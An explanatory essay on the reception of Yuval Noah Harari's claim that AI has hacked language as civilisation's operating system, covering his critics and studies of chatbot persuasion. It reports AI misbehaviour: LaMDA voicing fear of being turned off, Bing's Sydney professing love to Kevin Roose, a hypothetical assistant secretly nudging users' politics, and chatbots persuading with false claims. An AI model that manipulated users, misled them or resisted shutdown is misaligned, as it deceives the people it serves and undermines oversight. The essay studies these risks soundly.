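# Reception and criticism of Harari's claim that AI hacked civilisation's operating system

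## What Harari claimed in 2023, step by step

In the spring of 2023 the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in two essays that artificial intelligence had gained command of language, and with it a hold on human civilisation. He compared language's role in human culture to that of an operating system in a computer. Law, money, religion and politics all work through language, he reasoned, so a machine that can use it well can hack the system they depend on. Computer scientists, anthropologists, philosophers and economists have since disputed this operating-system claim, though some of them share the worry behind it.

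Harari trained as a medieval and military historian and teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He became famous through *Sapiens*, a history of humankind published in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014. The 2023 essays rely heavily on an idea he was already arguing for in those years.

### The thesis about stories

Harari (2015) wrote in *Why humans run the world* that a chimpanzee alone on an island would probably survive better than he would, but a thousand humans would easily beat a thousand chimpanzees because of how they cooperate. Ants and bees cooperate in large numbers but rigidly, while chimpanzees and wolves cooperate flexibly but only with animals they know personally. Harari argued that only humans cooperate flexibly with countless strangers, and that they can do so because they believe the same fictions. A dollar bill has no value in itself, but a stranger will trade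 bananas for it as long as millions of people believe the story that gives it value. Harari said the same of gods, nations and human rights, adding that you would find no rights inside a person if you cut one open. In an interview with Smithsonian Magazine, he said that other animals use communication to describe reality, while humans use it to create new realities.

On this account, whoever can invent the stories and get people to believe them has power over the institutions, and until recently only humans could invent them.

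### Language models in spring 2023

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Each time it makes a prediction during training, a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program to make the correct token slightly more likely. After enough repetitions, the program can write by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained GPT-4 this way and then fine-tuned it with human feedback, which means that people judged its answers and further training made the preferred kind more frequent. The company withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Neither stage has the stated aim of changing people's minds, though the second rewards answers that people like.

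OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'* (Mollman, 2023) called GPT-4 far more capable than ChatGPT. Ten days after GPT-4's release, The New York Times ran *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023). Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for criticising social media. On 28 April The Economist published an essay by Harari alone, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system* of human civilisation, which the Israeli news site Ynet reprinted as *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. On 29 April he made much the same argument in a talk in Montreux, Switzerland, *AI and the future of humanity* (2023).

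### The argument in six premises

Harari does not number his steps. In order, they run roughly like this:

1. Human culture consists of language.
2. AI has mastered language.
3. Mastery of language brings the power to shape what people believe, above all through fake intimacy.
4. AI can originate culture, which the printing press and the radio could not.
5. Democracy is a conversation, and it fails if AI hacks the language in which people hold it.
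6. So companies must test AI for safety before they release it, and AI must disclose that it is AI.

Premise 1 restates the story thesis, and the Economist essay reuses the old examples (human rights, gods, money). But the essential element changed between 2015 and 2023, from millions of people believing the same story to the medium in which someone tells it. A machine that can produce stories does not necessarily have people who believe them, so the argument depends on premise 3 to explain where the believers come from.

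Harari counts words, sounds and images as part of the "language" that AI has mastered. This broad usage makes more sense in light of a talk that March, in which Harris and Raskin had explained that the transformer, the program design behind these models, treats pictures, audio and even DNA as sequences with parts to predict, just as it treats text. Harari is vague about how good AI's mastery is. In the Economist essay he asks what would happen "once" a machine tells stories better than the average human, but a day later, in Montreux, he told his audience that AI was already gaining mastery at a level above the average human's.

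The argument depends mostly on premise 3, the move from language to power over belief, and Harari gives three reasons for it. First, a person who debates abortion or the war in Ukraine with a bot cannot persuade the bot, while the bot can refine its messages until they have a good chance of persuading the person. Second, people who feel attached to a chatbot may let it change their opinions. Third, if people come to rely on a single AI adviser for news and shopping, they will stop consulting the search engines, newspapers and advertisements that now compete to inform them.

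The asymmetry argument uses "hack" in a sense Harari had given earlier. In *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, he told Thompson (2018) that to hack a human being is to understand what happens in their body, brain and mind well enough to predict what they will do, and then usually to manipulate them. Neither 2023 essay offers evidence that language models understand individual people this well. In Montreux he described a mechanism, saying that the bot gets to know us better the longer we talk to it, but this statement does not measure how well it knows us.

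To support premise 4, that AI can originate culture, Harari contrasts AI with earlier tools. He argues that the printing press and the radio only spread human ideas, whereas AI "can create completely new ideas". He qualifies this by saying that AI will probably imitate the human examples it learned from at first. His example is QAnon, the American conspiracy movement whose followers treated anonymous online messages as a sacred text. As far as he knows, humans wrote all those messages, but a future cult might revere scripture written by AI.

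Premise 5, about democracy, also explains why Harari considers regulation urgent. Citizens of a democracy decide how to regulate a technology by talking about it, so if AI ruins that conversation first, they lose the means of regulating AI. Harari uses the same idea to answer the objection that caution would let dictatorships take the lead. He replies that unregulated AI would cause social chaos, which autocrats can contain more easily than open societies can.

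Harari models the remedies in premise 6 on medicine. Drug companies must test for side effects before they sell a drug, and he wants an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for AI. In Montreux he added that research could continue and only release should wait. The disclosure rule would create a legal duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. He saw a further advantage in this rule because a democracy could adopt it without waiting for anyone else. He said it would not infringe free expression because bots have no right to it.

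### The engineer and the chatbot

Harari gives one real example of a person whom a chatbot moved to act, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine. Google had assigned Lemoine to test whether LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, showed prejudice, for instance against certain religions. Lemoine, who describes himself as a Christian mystic priest, continued the conversations out of his own interest, Michigan Public (2022) reported. When he asked LaMDA what it was afraid of, it produced a reply about a "very deep fear of being turned off", which would be like death, according to CNN (2022). On 11 June 2022, a Washington Post story by Tiku (2022), *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, made public Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient. Google, which had already put him on leave, fired him in July.

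Harari thinks the claim of sentience was probably false, and he finds it less interesting than the fact that Lemoine risked a lucrative job for the sake of a chatbot. If a program can get someone to do that, Harari asks, what else might it get people to do? He then turns to politics, arguing that intimacy is the most efficient weapon in a battle for minds and that AI can now mass-produce it.

Lemoine was attached to LaMDA, and told Guterl (2022), in *How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend, the Machine*, that they had become friends. The rest of the inference is weaker. Google said it dismissed him for breaking its data security rules, and Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, reported that the company also objected to his attempt to hire a lawyer. Lemoine himself linked his suspension to ethical concerns he had been raising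 inside Google, and he told Guterl that the story had drifted far from what he was originally trying to do. So he may have risked his job partly over a quarrel with his employer. These accounts also don't suggest that anyone was using LaMDA to steer him. His case can show that a chatbot may inspire loyalty, but not how often this happens or whether a campaign could turn that loyalty into votes.

The example also does little to support the disclosure rule. Lemoine knew he was talking to a program, since testing it was his job. Disclosure might help someone who mistakes a bot for a fellow citizen in an online argument, but it would not have helped Lemoine.

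Others saw the danger before Harari did. CNN noted that Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who worked on AI ethics at Google until their departures in 2020 and 2021, said they had warned the company that people could come to believe such technology was sentient.

### "Can now hack" and "has thereby hacked"

Five weeks separate the two essays, and they differ more than their shared phrases suggest.

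| | Harari and colleagues, New York Times, 24 March | Harari, The Economist, 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| The hack | AI "can now hack and manipulate" the operating system | AI "has thereby hacked" it |
| US elections | By 2028 humans might no longer run the presidential race | Imagine AI tools mass-producing political content in the 2024 race |
| Living inside a machine's "hallucinations" or "dreams" | "Soon we will" | "In the coming decades, we might" |
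| Consciousness | No mention | No indication that AI has any |
| Remedy | Buy time; deploy no faster than cultures can safely absorb | Safety checks before release; compulsory disclosure |

The change from "can" to "has" makes the claim bolder, but both essays report the same new capability, not an event. In the sentence before the "has" claim, Harari says only that AI has gained remarkable abilities to manipulate and generate language, and his "thereby" equates the hack with having those abilities. The New York Times essay describes AI as "seizing the master key to civilization", and someone can hold a key without having used it. Harari cites nothing that happened between March and April to explain the new tense, and he drops it later in the Economist essay, where he writes that "when AI hacks language", it could destroy our ability to have meaningful conversations.

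The forecasts do not all change in the same direction. The later essay is more cautious about the prospect of living inside a culture made by machines. Harari's remark about the 2028 election concerns who will run the campaign, while for 2024 he only invites readers to imagine a flood of content, without saying how it would affect the result. The different dates therefore do not mean that he brought a prediction forward by four years.

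Much of the argument is prediction, including the AI-written scriptures, the all-purpose oracle and the collapse of democracy. Harari's claims about the present are narrower. He says that culture rests on language, that AI has command of language, that it can create new ideas, and that it has "just gained the ability to mass-produce intimate relationships". He and his co-authors also say that social media algorithms have already "unraveled democracy". The claim about intimacy is the boldest of these, and Lemoine is the only case he cites for it.

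### Where the operating-system image came from

The image predates both essays. On 9 March 2023, before the launch of GPT-4, Harris and Raskin spoke to technologists and decision-makers at a private gathering in San Francisco. The talk was later posted as *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Raskin quoted their friend Harari as saying that AI is to the virtual and symbolic world what nuclear weapons are to the physical one. Explaining what Harari meant, Raskin said that everything humans do "runs on top of language", so persuasive stories from non-humans would be "like a zero-day vulnerability for the operating system of humanity". A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that its makers do not yet know about and so have had no time to fix.

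Raskin credits Harari with the nuclear comparison but uses the operating-system phrase in his own explanation of it. The transcript doesn't show which of them thought of the phrase. This is the most careful of the wordings, because an attacker may or may not exploit a vulnerability. By 24 March the claim was that AI "can" hack the system, and by the end of April it was that AI had done so.

Much else in the essays was already in the talk. The New York Times essay repeats the talk's opening comparison with a risky aeroplane, which rests on a survey of AI researchers, and its account of social media as humanity's lost "first contact" with AI. The podcast version of the talk, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), came out on the same day as that essay. The Economist essay, which Harari signed alone, shares with the talk the contest for intimacy and the line that AI, unlike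 nuclear weapons, can make more powerful versions of itself. The talk also helps explain the election dates. Raskin had said that 2024 would be "the last human election", after which humans might serve as figureheads while the side with more computing power won. By that reasoning, 2028 would be the first election that humans no longer ran.

### What Harari conceded

Harari wrote in The Economist that there was no indication that AI was conscious. His argument does not depend on consciousness, because a chatbot can inspire feelings without having any. In Montreux he also granted that AI was still far from moving competently through the physical world, and he thought it very unlikely that artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level ability in every area, already existed.

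Harari also granted that AI could bring large benefits, such as cures for cancer and help with the ecological crisis. But the essay openly argues one side. He said that the people who develop AI already talk about its benefits enough, and that the job of historians and philosophers like himself "is to point out the dangers". He said much the same in October 2024, in a conversation with Raskin that the Center for Humane Technology published as *Yuval Noah Harari*, and added that self-driving vehicles were likely to save a million lives a year.

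Conceding that AI has benefits weakens the argument less than it seems to. In the New York Times essay, Harari and his two co-authors compare those benefits to a skyscraper and write that its height does not matter if the foundation collapses. Anyone who accepts that comparison will not weigh cancer cures against the risk to democracy, because the cures would be lost in the collapse too. The argument then depends on whether the foundation is really in danger, and the only support the essays give for that is the step from command of language to power over belief.

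## Does fluency in language give AI power over people?

On 25 March 2023, the day after the New York Times essay appeared, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa went through it almost line by line in a Twitter thread. He agreed that GPT-4 was fluent but disputed the inference that fluency gives AI power over what people believe. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran experiments large enough to test that inference.

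### A speaker who cannot see the audience

Giansiracusa (2023) argued that a manipulator has to measure how words affect people. Donald Trump could watch his crowds and see what his supporters did after a speech, and Google knows which advertisements a person is likely to click. GPT-4 might manipulate someone by accident, as when a chatbot urged the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife, but it could not tell what its conversations led people to do. On this view, Harari and his co-authors had used "mastery of language" to mean both writing good sentences and controlling their effects, and GPT-4 could do only the first.

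Giansiracusa made a similar complaint about the essay's comparison with chess. The essay pointed out that no human can hope to beat a computer at chess, and asked what would happen when the same became true in art, politics or religion. He called this a leap, because chess is a rigid game and nobody has defined winning in the other cases. The objection is strong for art and religion but weaker for politics, where elections have winners and pollsters can measure changes of opinion.

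The essay also referred to the "exponential speed" of AI development. Giansiracusa replied that many curves that look exponential turn out to be logistic, climbing steeply and then flattening. He expected the supply of data to become a problem, since companies were already training their models on most of the text that humans had written. He called continued exponential progress "an assumption, not a fact", but did not predict a plateau. His point was fair given what was known in 2023, though no plateau had arrived by late 2026.

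He also liked much of the essay, writing "Amen to this" beside the comparison with drug testing and "YES YES YES" beside the passage on democracy as a conversation. The second comment is slightly at odds with the rest of the thread, because the democracy passage assumes the power he denied to GPT-4. But he thought manipulation by AI was a real risk at the end of "a long road", so much of his disagreement with Harari was about timing.

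### Prediction without understanding

Emily Bender, a linguist and one of the best-known AI-ethics critics, recommended the thread the same day, describing it as "debunking yet more #AIhype" (post preserved by upcarta, 2023). Her post criticised The New York Times for printing the essay but did not discuss Harari's reasoning. Her judgement rests on an older theory about language models in general.

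Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors argued in a 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" that a language model learns from the form of language, that is, which words tend to appear near which others. On their account, meaning connects words to something outside the text, such as the things they describe or what a speaker means to convey, and a model trained only on text has no access to that connection. It strings together likely sequences of words, partly by chance (hence "stochastic"), and understands them no better than a parrot does. The reader supplies the meaning, because people who meet fluent language tend to imagine a mind behind it. Horgan (2026), in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, illustrated this tendency with ELIZA, a 1960s program that some users credited with empathy even though it typically turned their statements back into questions.

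This is a good argument against the word "mastery", if mastering a language includes understanding it. But it does little to weaken Harari's third premise, that mastery brings power over belief, and may even help his case. If people trusted ELIZA, a program can affect them without understanding language. Harari had said much the same about feelings.

Bender's later book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, *The AI Con* (2025), extends the charge of hype to warnings of doom. Bender and Hanna criticise the story that machines with minds of their own will kill everyone. Harari's operating-system claim does not depend on AI having a mind or killing anyone, so their criticism applies more to his tone than to his argument.

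### The debate with LeCun

Later that spring the French magazine Le Point brought Harari together by video with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who then led AI research at Meta. In *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence*, Grallet and Pons (2023) began by asking both men to define intelligence. LeCun said that it meant perceiving a situation, planning a response and acting to achieve a goal. Harari called it the ability to solve problems, which even a single-celled organism has when it looks for food, and he distinguished it from consciousness. A language model easily meets Harari's definition, but it would have to plan to meet LeCun's. LeCun thought that machines able to plan would also have something like emotions, since emotions are often anticipations of good or bad outcomes.

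LeCun said that ChatGPT did not endanger democracy at the moment. He considered the models of the time good writing assistants but poor sources of information, and he worried mainly that companies kept them closed to outside researchers. Harari replied with a sharper version of his argument about intimacy. He described an AI assistant that serves a user's interests 95% of the time, so that the user comes to trust it and stops reading newspapers. Occasionally, it shifts the user's political views in a direction chosen by its developers.

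LeCun predicted that everyone would soon deal with the digital world through such assistants, and agreed that "very bad things could happen" if the people in control meant harm. He argued that future AI systems should be open and crowdsourced like Wikipedia, which people trust because many volunteers check one another's work. He also thought that people adapt, and that those who had grown up with the internet already took everything on it "with a huge grain of salt".

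The comparison with Wikipedia fits how a model is built better than how it is used. Every reader of a Wikipedia article sees the same text and can look up who changed it, but a conversation with an assistant is private, so a user whom the assistant steers can't easily compare its answers with those other people received.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found his own company. At Davos in January 2026, he said that language models had been so successful "because language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He said they could pass the bar exam and write code but could not deal with the physical world, which was why nobody had a domestic robot. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also thought models were "nowhere near" human-level intelligence, although Kahn noted that advanced systems had begun to tackle unproved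 mathematical conjectures.

LeCun made his remark to dispute the idea that language models lead to human-level intelligence. Harari's argument doesn't depend on that idea, because the institutions he worried about all work through words. If language is the easy part of intelligence, then AI has acquired the ability that matters to his argument before the harder ones.

LeCun's reason is a stronger objection to Harari's claim. LeCun said that language models lack a "world model", an internal picture of cause and effect, and so cannot predict the consequences of their actions. Giansiracusa had said something similar about GPT-4 and its audience. If persuading people requires this kind of foresight, a program that is merely fluent should be bad at it.

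### What chatbots did to opinions

AI is fairly good at persuading people. In the largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025), UK adults had more than 91,000 conversations with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. With the strongest model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, participants' final opinions differed by almost 12 points from those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

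The ordinary models in this experiment received no information about their effect on people beyond the replies on the screen. The researchers also built the measure that Giansiracusa had found missing, by training a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasion effect of open-source models, but only about 0.6 to that of models that companies had already refined. So developers can give a program feedback about its power over people, but it persuades quite well without that feedback. The method also made a small open model at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, which is a problem for LeCun's faith in openness, because propagandists can download open models too.

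Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned participants in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a real election. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, as Bailey and Torres (2025) reported in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The shift was in how people rated the candidates, not in votes cast. It was larger than video advertisements usually achieve, even though, as Nature Asia (2025) noted, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

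Neither experiment tested AI against skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did so in 18,978 conversations, and cited Harari's Economist essay among the warnings about such systems. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

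| Human persuaders | Their persuasion effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters still lost by about four points. They drew level only when the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match theirs. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down.

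These results supersede the 2023 doubts about AI's capability. Fluency was enough to change opinions in a short conversation, and to do so better than experts. The chatbots persuaded strangers by giving them a lot of information very quickly, rather than through the intimacy or close knowledge of the individual that Harari had expected. In the 2025 experiments, giving models personal information about the participants added less than half a point on average. Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence worked better than every other strategy, including storytelling, which fits somewhat poorly with Harari's theory that stories are central to human cooperation.

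Some of that information was false. Across the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but when they told the strongest model to rely on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, added that accuracy was a particular problem when chatbots supported right-wing positions. The unreliability that LeCun had treated as a weakness of language models is a problem for anyone seeking the truth, but it does less to limit the models' power to persuade. In the contest with the debaters, people could hardly tell whether their partner was making things up, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

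### From opinions to actions

Harari used the Lemoine case to ask what else a chatbot might get people to do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. People given a £1 bonus gave about 15 pence more of it to Save the Children after talking to the AI than after talking to a professional fundraiser.

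Signing a petition takes little effort, however, and the extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most also did not produce the most signatures. This looks more like mobilising supporters, which campaigns value highly, than like the rewriting of beliefs that the operating-system claim implies.

### Attention is scarce and opinions drift back

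All these participants had agreed to take part and were paid. Outside an experiment, somebody first has to get people to listen. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who often criticise AI hype, argued in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* (2023) that the bottleneck had always been distributing disinformation, not producing it, and that AI had not changed this.

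Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure how far chatbots' political influence is limited by people's willingness to talk to them. In surveys of more than 10,000 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. The team then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk politics with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering a dollar to do so, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would change about 57,000 votes.

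They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary advertising, but their assumptions heavily favour the chatbot. They assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the survey, while video advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect. The experts they consulted gave a median guess of 14%, which would cut the cost of ordinary advertising to about $7 per voter persuaded.

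In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections and concluded that AI did not have the large effects people had predicted, and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered more. This did not surprise them, because American campaigns spend billions on persuasion, yet field experiments often find that the average effect on people's choice of candidate is close to zero. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues expect persuasion to remain difficult, because most people will go on consuming little political news however much they use AI.

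Harari made no firm forecast for 2024 that this quiet result could refute, but it does count against the urgency of the essays. His prediction about the 2028 race, which Giansiracusa answered with "Nope", cannot be tested for another two years. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns have begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

AI's persuasive effect also fades with time. A month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. When researchers followed up with participants from the contest with the debaters five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. A change of two points could decide a close election, but it is a small effect from a conversation that most voters would never have started.

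### People who come back every day

The attention objection applies best to an outsider who wants to reach voters, and less well to a company whose chatbot people already consult. Hundreds of millions of people talk to a chatbot every week, some of them about politics, and nobody has to buy an advertisement to reach them. Harari's example in Le Point was of this kind, an adviser that people choose and trust. Most of the experiments measured the effect of a single conversation with a stranger, so they provide little evidence about such an adviser.

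In a 2025 study led by Cathy Mengying Fang, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, assigning them at random to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it, and they socialised less with other people. The researchers did not control how much anyone used it, so lonely people may have used it more. The study supports Harari's claim that some people grow attached to chatbots, but because the researchers did not try to change anyone's opinions, it does not show whether this attachment gives anyone power over their views.

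Chen and colleagues think it very likely that chatbots will become more persuasive as users come to trust them, but their experiments did not test this. They did find that the chatbot shifted opinions on immigration by the same amount whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI. This is evidence against the idea that requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AIs will make people harder to persuade.

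## Disputes over the words "operating system", "alien" and "agent"

The experiments show that a chatbot can change a stranger's opinion in a few minutes, but not that language is civilisation's operating system or that AI has hacked it. Harari uses this metaphor to support two of his premises, that culture consists of language and that AI can create culture as well as spread it. Some of his critics object to the metaphor and to the words "alien" and "agent", which he has come to rely on since 2023.

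### What an operating system does

An operating system, such as Windows or Linux, is the program that manages a computer's other programs. To write to the disk, a word processor must send a request to the operating system, whose core, the kernel, checks whether the program has permission and then carries out or rejects the request. Hacking a system means making it do something its owner has not allowed, usually by exploiting a flaw. Hackers often try to raise their permissions, so that a program that could open only its own files can read everyone's.

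The comparison of language to an operating system partly works, because courts, banks and churches have little in common but all depend on language. Anyone who corrupted it would not have to attack each of them separately. Harari began his Economist essay by noting that people had always feared machines that would kill, enslave or replace them by physical means, and the comparison explains why he thought those fears too narrow.

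The comparison fails because language has nothing like a kernel. A kernel carries out a permitted instruction automatically, but a listener may misunderstand a sentence, laugh at it or ask who is speaking. Hacking a system also means more than using it well. A word processor makes correct requests to an operating system without breaking into it, and a fluent AI uses language in much the same way. To call AI a hacker, Harari has to show that it gained some power that nobody meant to give it.

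Raskin's version of the metaphor at least suggested a flaw, people's readiness to believe a persuasive story. But the term "zero-day vulnerability" fits poorly, because preachers and advertisers have exploited that readiness for centuries.

### Roose and Sydney

Anthropologists have a different objection to premise 1. Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, accept that language and culture depend on each other but argue that Harari, Harris and Raskin treat the two as "fixedly interdependent". In their view, speakers keep changing the relationship as they talk. People in a conversation build meaning together from shared conventions and their situation, so neither side can simply impose it on the other.

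Their example is the conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him. They read it as a drama in two acts and study only the words, without assuming anything about what either party felt.

Early in the first act, Roose asked for the chatbot's code name. It declined, apologised and gave a reason, as polite English speakers do to soften a refusal. Roose, however, broke the conventions by ignoring questions the chatbot asked about him. He kept calling it a friend while pressing it to describe its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality. When it produced lists of destructive acts, a safety filter deleted them. Jones and colleagues compare these deletions to a "repair", in which a speaker takes back something inappropriate. Roose refused to accept the repair and asked for more, which usually starts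 an argument between two people. The chatbot produced an angry reply, accusing him of manipulation and asking him to leave it alone, and he apologised.

The second act began after Roose returned to the same subject. The chatbot asked, "Can I tell you a secret?", a standard way to get a listener's consent to a new topic, and then declared its love. Roose later wrote that this came out of nowhere, but Jones and colleagues think it fitted the conversation quite well, because he had spent the whole time asking for secrets and professing friendship. They also point out that the chatbot reused his words skilfully. When he said he suspected "love-bombing", which means manipulating someone by smothering them with affection, it replied that it wanted to "love-learn" him, then coined "love-teach" and "love-grow".

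These coinages are some evidence for premise 4. Jones and colleagues consider them creative and think such inventions could spread beyond the conversation. But the chatbot built them from Roose's own word and the conventions of lovers' talk, and they will enter the culture only if people start using them.

It is a little unfair to charge Harari with seeing the relationship as fixed, since his main subject as a historian is how new stories replace old ones. He does treat the direction of control as fixed, because he assumes that whoever masters language can change culture. The Roose transcript is a good counterexample, but it is only one conversation, and Roose was a reporter trying to provoke the machine. Two parties can also build a meaning together without having equal influence. The victim of a confidence trick contributes to the conversation too, and in the persuasion experiments, before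 the participant typed anything, the researchers had decided which view the chatbot would argue for.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge the danger, writing that skill in conversation can serve "as a resource for social manipulation" and that people can use politeness to coerce one another. They are just as critical of the linguist Noam Chomsky, who with two co-authors had dismissed ChatGPT as linguistically incompetent and written that "we can only laugh or cry" at the popularity of such systems. Jones and colleagues judge chatbots by what the anthropologist Dell Hymes called communicative competence, the ability to say what suits the occasion, rather than by knowledge of language structure, as Chomsky did. By that standard, they find Sydney surprisingly good. They think Chomsky underestimated how closely language and culture are connected, and that Harari underestimated how much this connection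 changes.

### From words to paperwork

Harari restated premise 1 more boldly at Davos in January 2026, in the World Economic Forum talk *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He argued that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already thinks better than many people. "Therefore, anything made of words will be taken over by AI," he said, applying this to law, books and religion. He thought religions based on sacred texts were especially vulnerable, because no human can remember every word of every Jewish book but an AI easily can.

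An AI doesn't gain legal or religious authority just by mastering language. A statute and a parody of a statute both consist of words, and an AI can write either, but the statute binds people because a parliament passed it and officials will enforce it. Similarly, an AI that knew every Jewish text would have a rabbi's authority only if a community gave it that authority.

Harari also retreated from premise 1 in the same talk. He said that people have feelings and a kind of wisdom that words cannot express, and that there is "zero evidence" that AI feels anything. He added that law and religion have always involved a tension between the letter and the spirit. If so, culture consists of more than language.

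The moderator, a neuroscientist, suggested that people might keep valuing human authors, just as they still watch Olympic sprinters even though cars are faster. Harari asked her whether she would follow a human financial adviser with a life story or an AI with better advice. His reply is a good one about finance but weaker about literature, because some readers want to hear from another person.

Harari's talk at the Milan Leadership Forum, published on 30 October 2026, supports the argument better. *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)* (Neely, 2026) summarises it as a response to people who point out that an AI dropped in a jungle could not mine iron or build an army of robots. Harari replied that all intelligence depends on its surroundings, and that over thousands of years humans have built institutions where words achieve what once took muscle. For example, a banker who is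 no good at felling trees can have a forest cleared by sending documents through the financial system. He called AI a "native bureaucrat" that can hold more of the paperwork than any banker or bishop.

Harari had made this argument before Milan. In 2024 he told Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that the best tax lawyer in America would be helpless in the savannah, but inside the legal system is "more powerful than all the lions in the world put together". He gave much the same account in his 2026 Tanner Lecture at Oxford, according to Video Highlight's summary, *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*. The summary's title shows that the old metaphor is still used alongside the new argument.

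The bureaucratic version fixes the metaphor's biggest fault by including permissions. A program that decides on loans can put its decisions into effect because a bank has connected it to the money, so it does not have to charm anyone. Neely, who considers most of Harari's forecasts speculative, writes that a system holds institutional power once an organisation connects it to decisions, money and permissions, whether or not anyone calls it an agent.

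But with this repair, Harari can no longer use the word "hack", because a program that an administrator has given full access has not broken in. Harari's own best example also involves power that is granted. At Davos he had warned that governments might one day recognise AIs as legal persons. Harari (2026) recounted in *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* that in June Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a new legal category for non-human companies. These companies could own property, hire staff, sue people and donate to political campaigns, with no human taking part in the decisions. They could have human shareholders but would not need them. If Argentina goes through with this, AI will have gained its power through an act of government that a later government could repeal.

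Harari doubts that taking the power back would be easy. He told Gardels that a company can switch off one faulty system, but nobody can shut down all the world's hospitals, schools and armies once AI runs through them. This is a serious argument about dependence, and it doesn't require AI to hack anything or do much persuading. It also calls for different remedies from the disclosure rule. Neely proposes audit trails, a way to contest decisions, and a named person with the authority to override the system.

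### Language without a speaker

The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek accepts more of Harari's account than most critics do. In *HARARI’S 2030s*, published in August, Žižek (2026) responds to a short talk in which Harari predicted that the world would be unrecognisable by 2030. Žižek agrees that humanity as we knew it is ending, and that language is becoming an agent rather than a tool that humans use. But he asks whether a language with no subjects, meaning no one who speaks it, "still function[s] as language". He also doubts that language can be reduced to calculation and the expression of emotion.

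Žižek also doubts the claim that AI knows us better than we know ourselves. He argues that people are opaque to themselves because they have an unconscious, and that human freedom rests on what Freud called the death drive, which Žižek describes as the choice of nothing. He leaves open how far AI has anything similar.

His question about subjects matters for whether an AI means what it writes, but much less for the argument Harari made in Milan. If a bank acts on a letter refusing a mortgage, the letter works as a refusal even if no one meant it.

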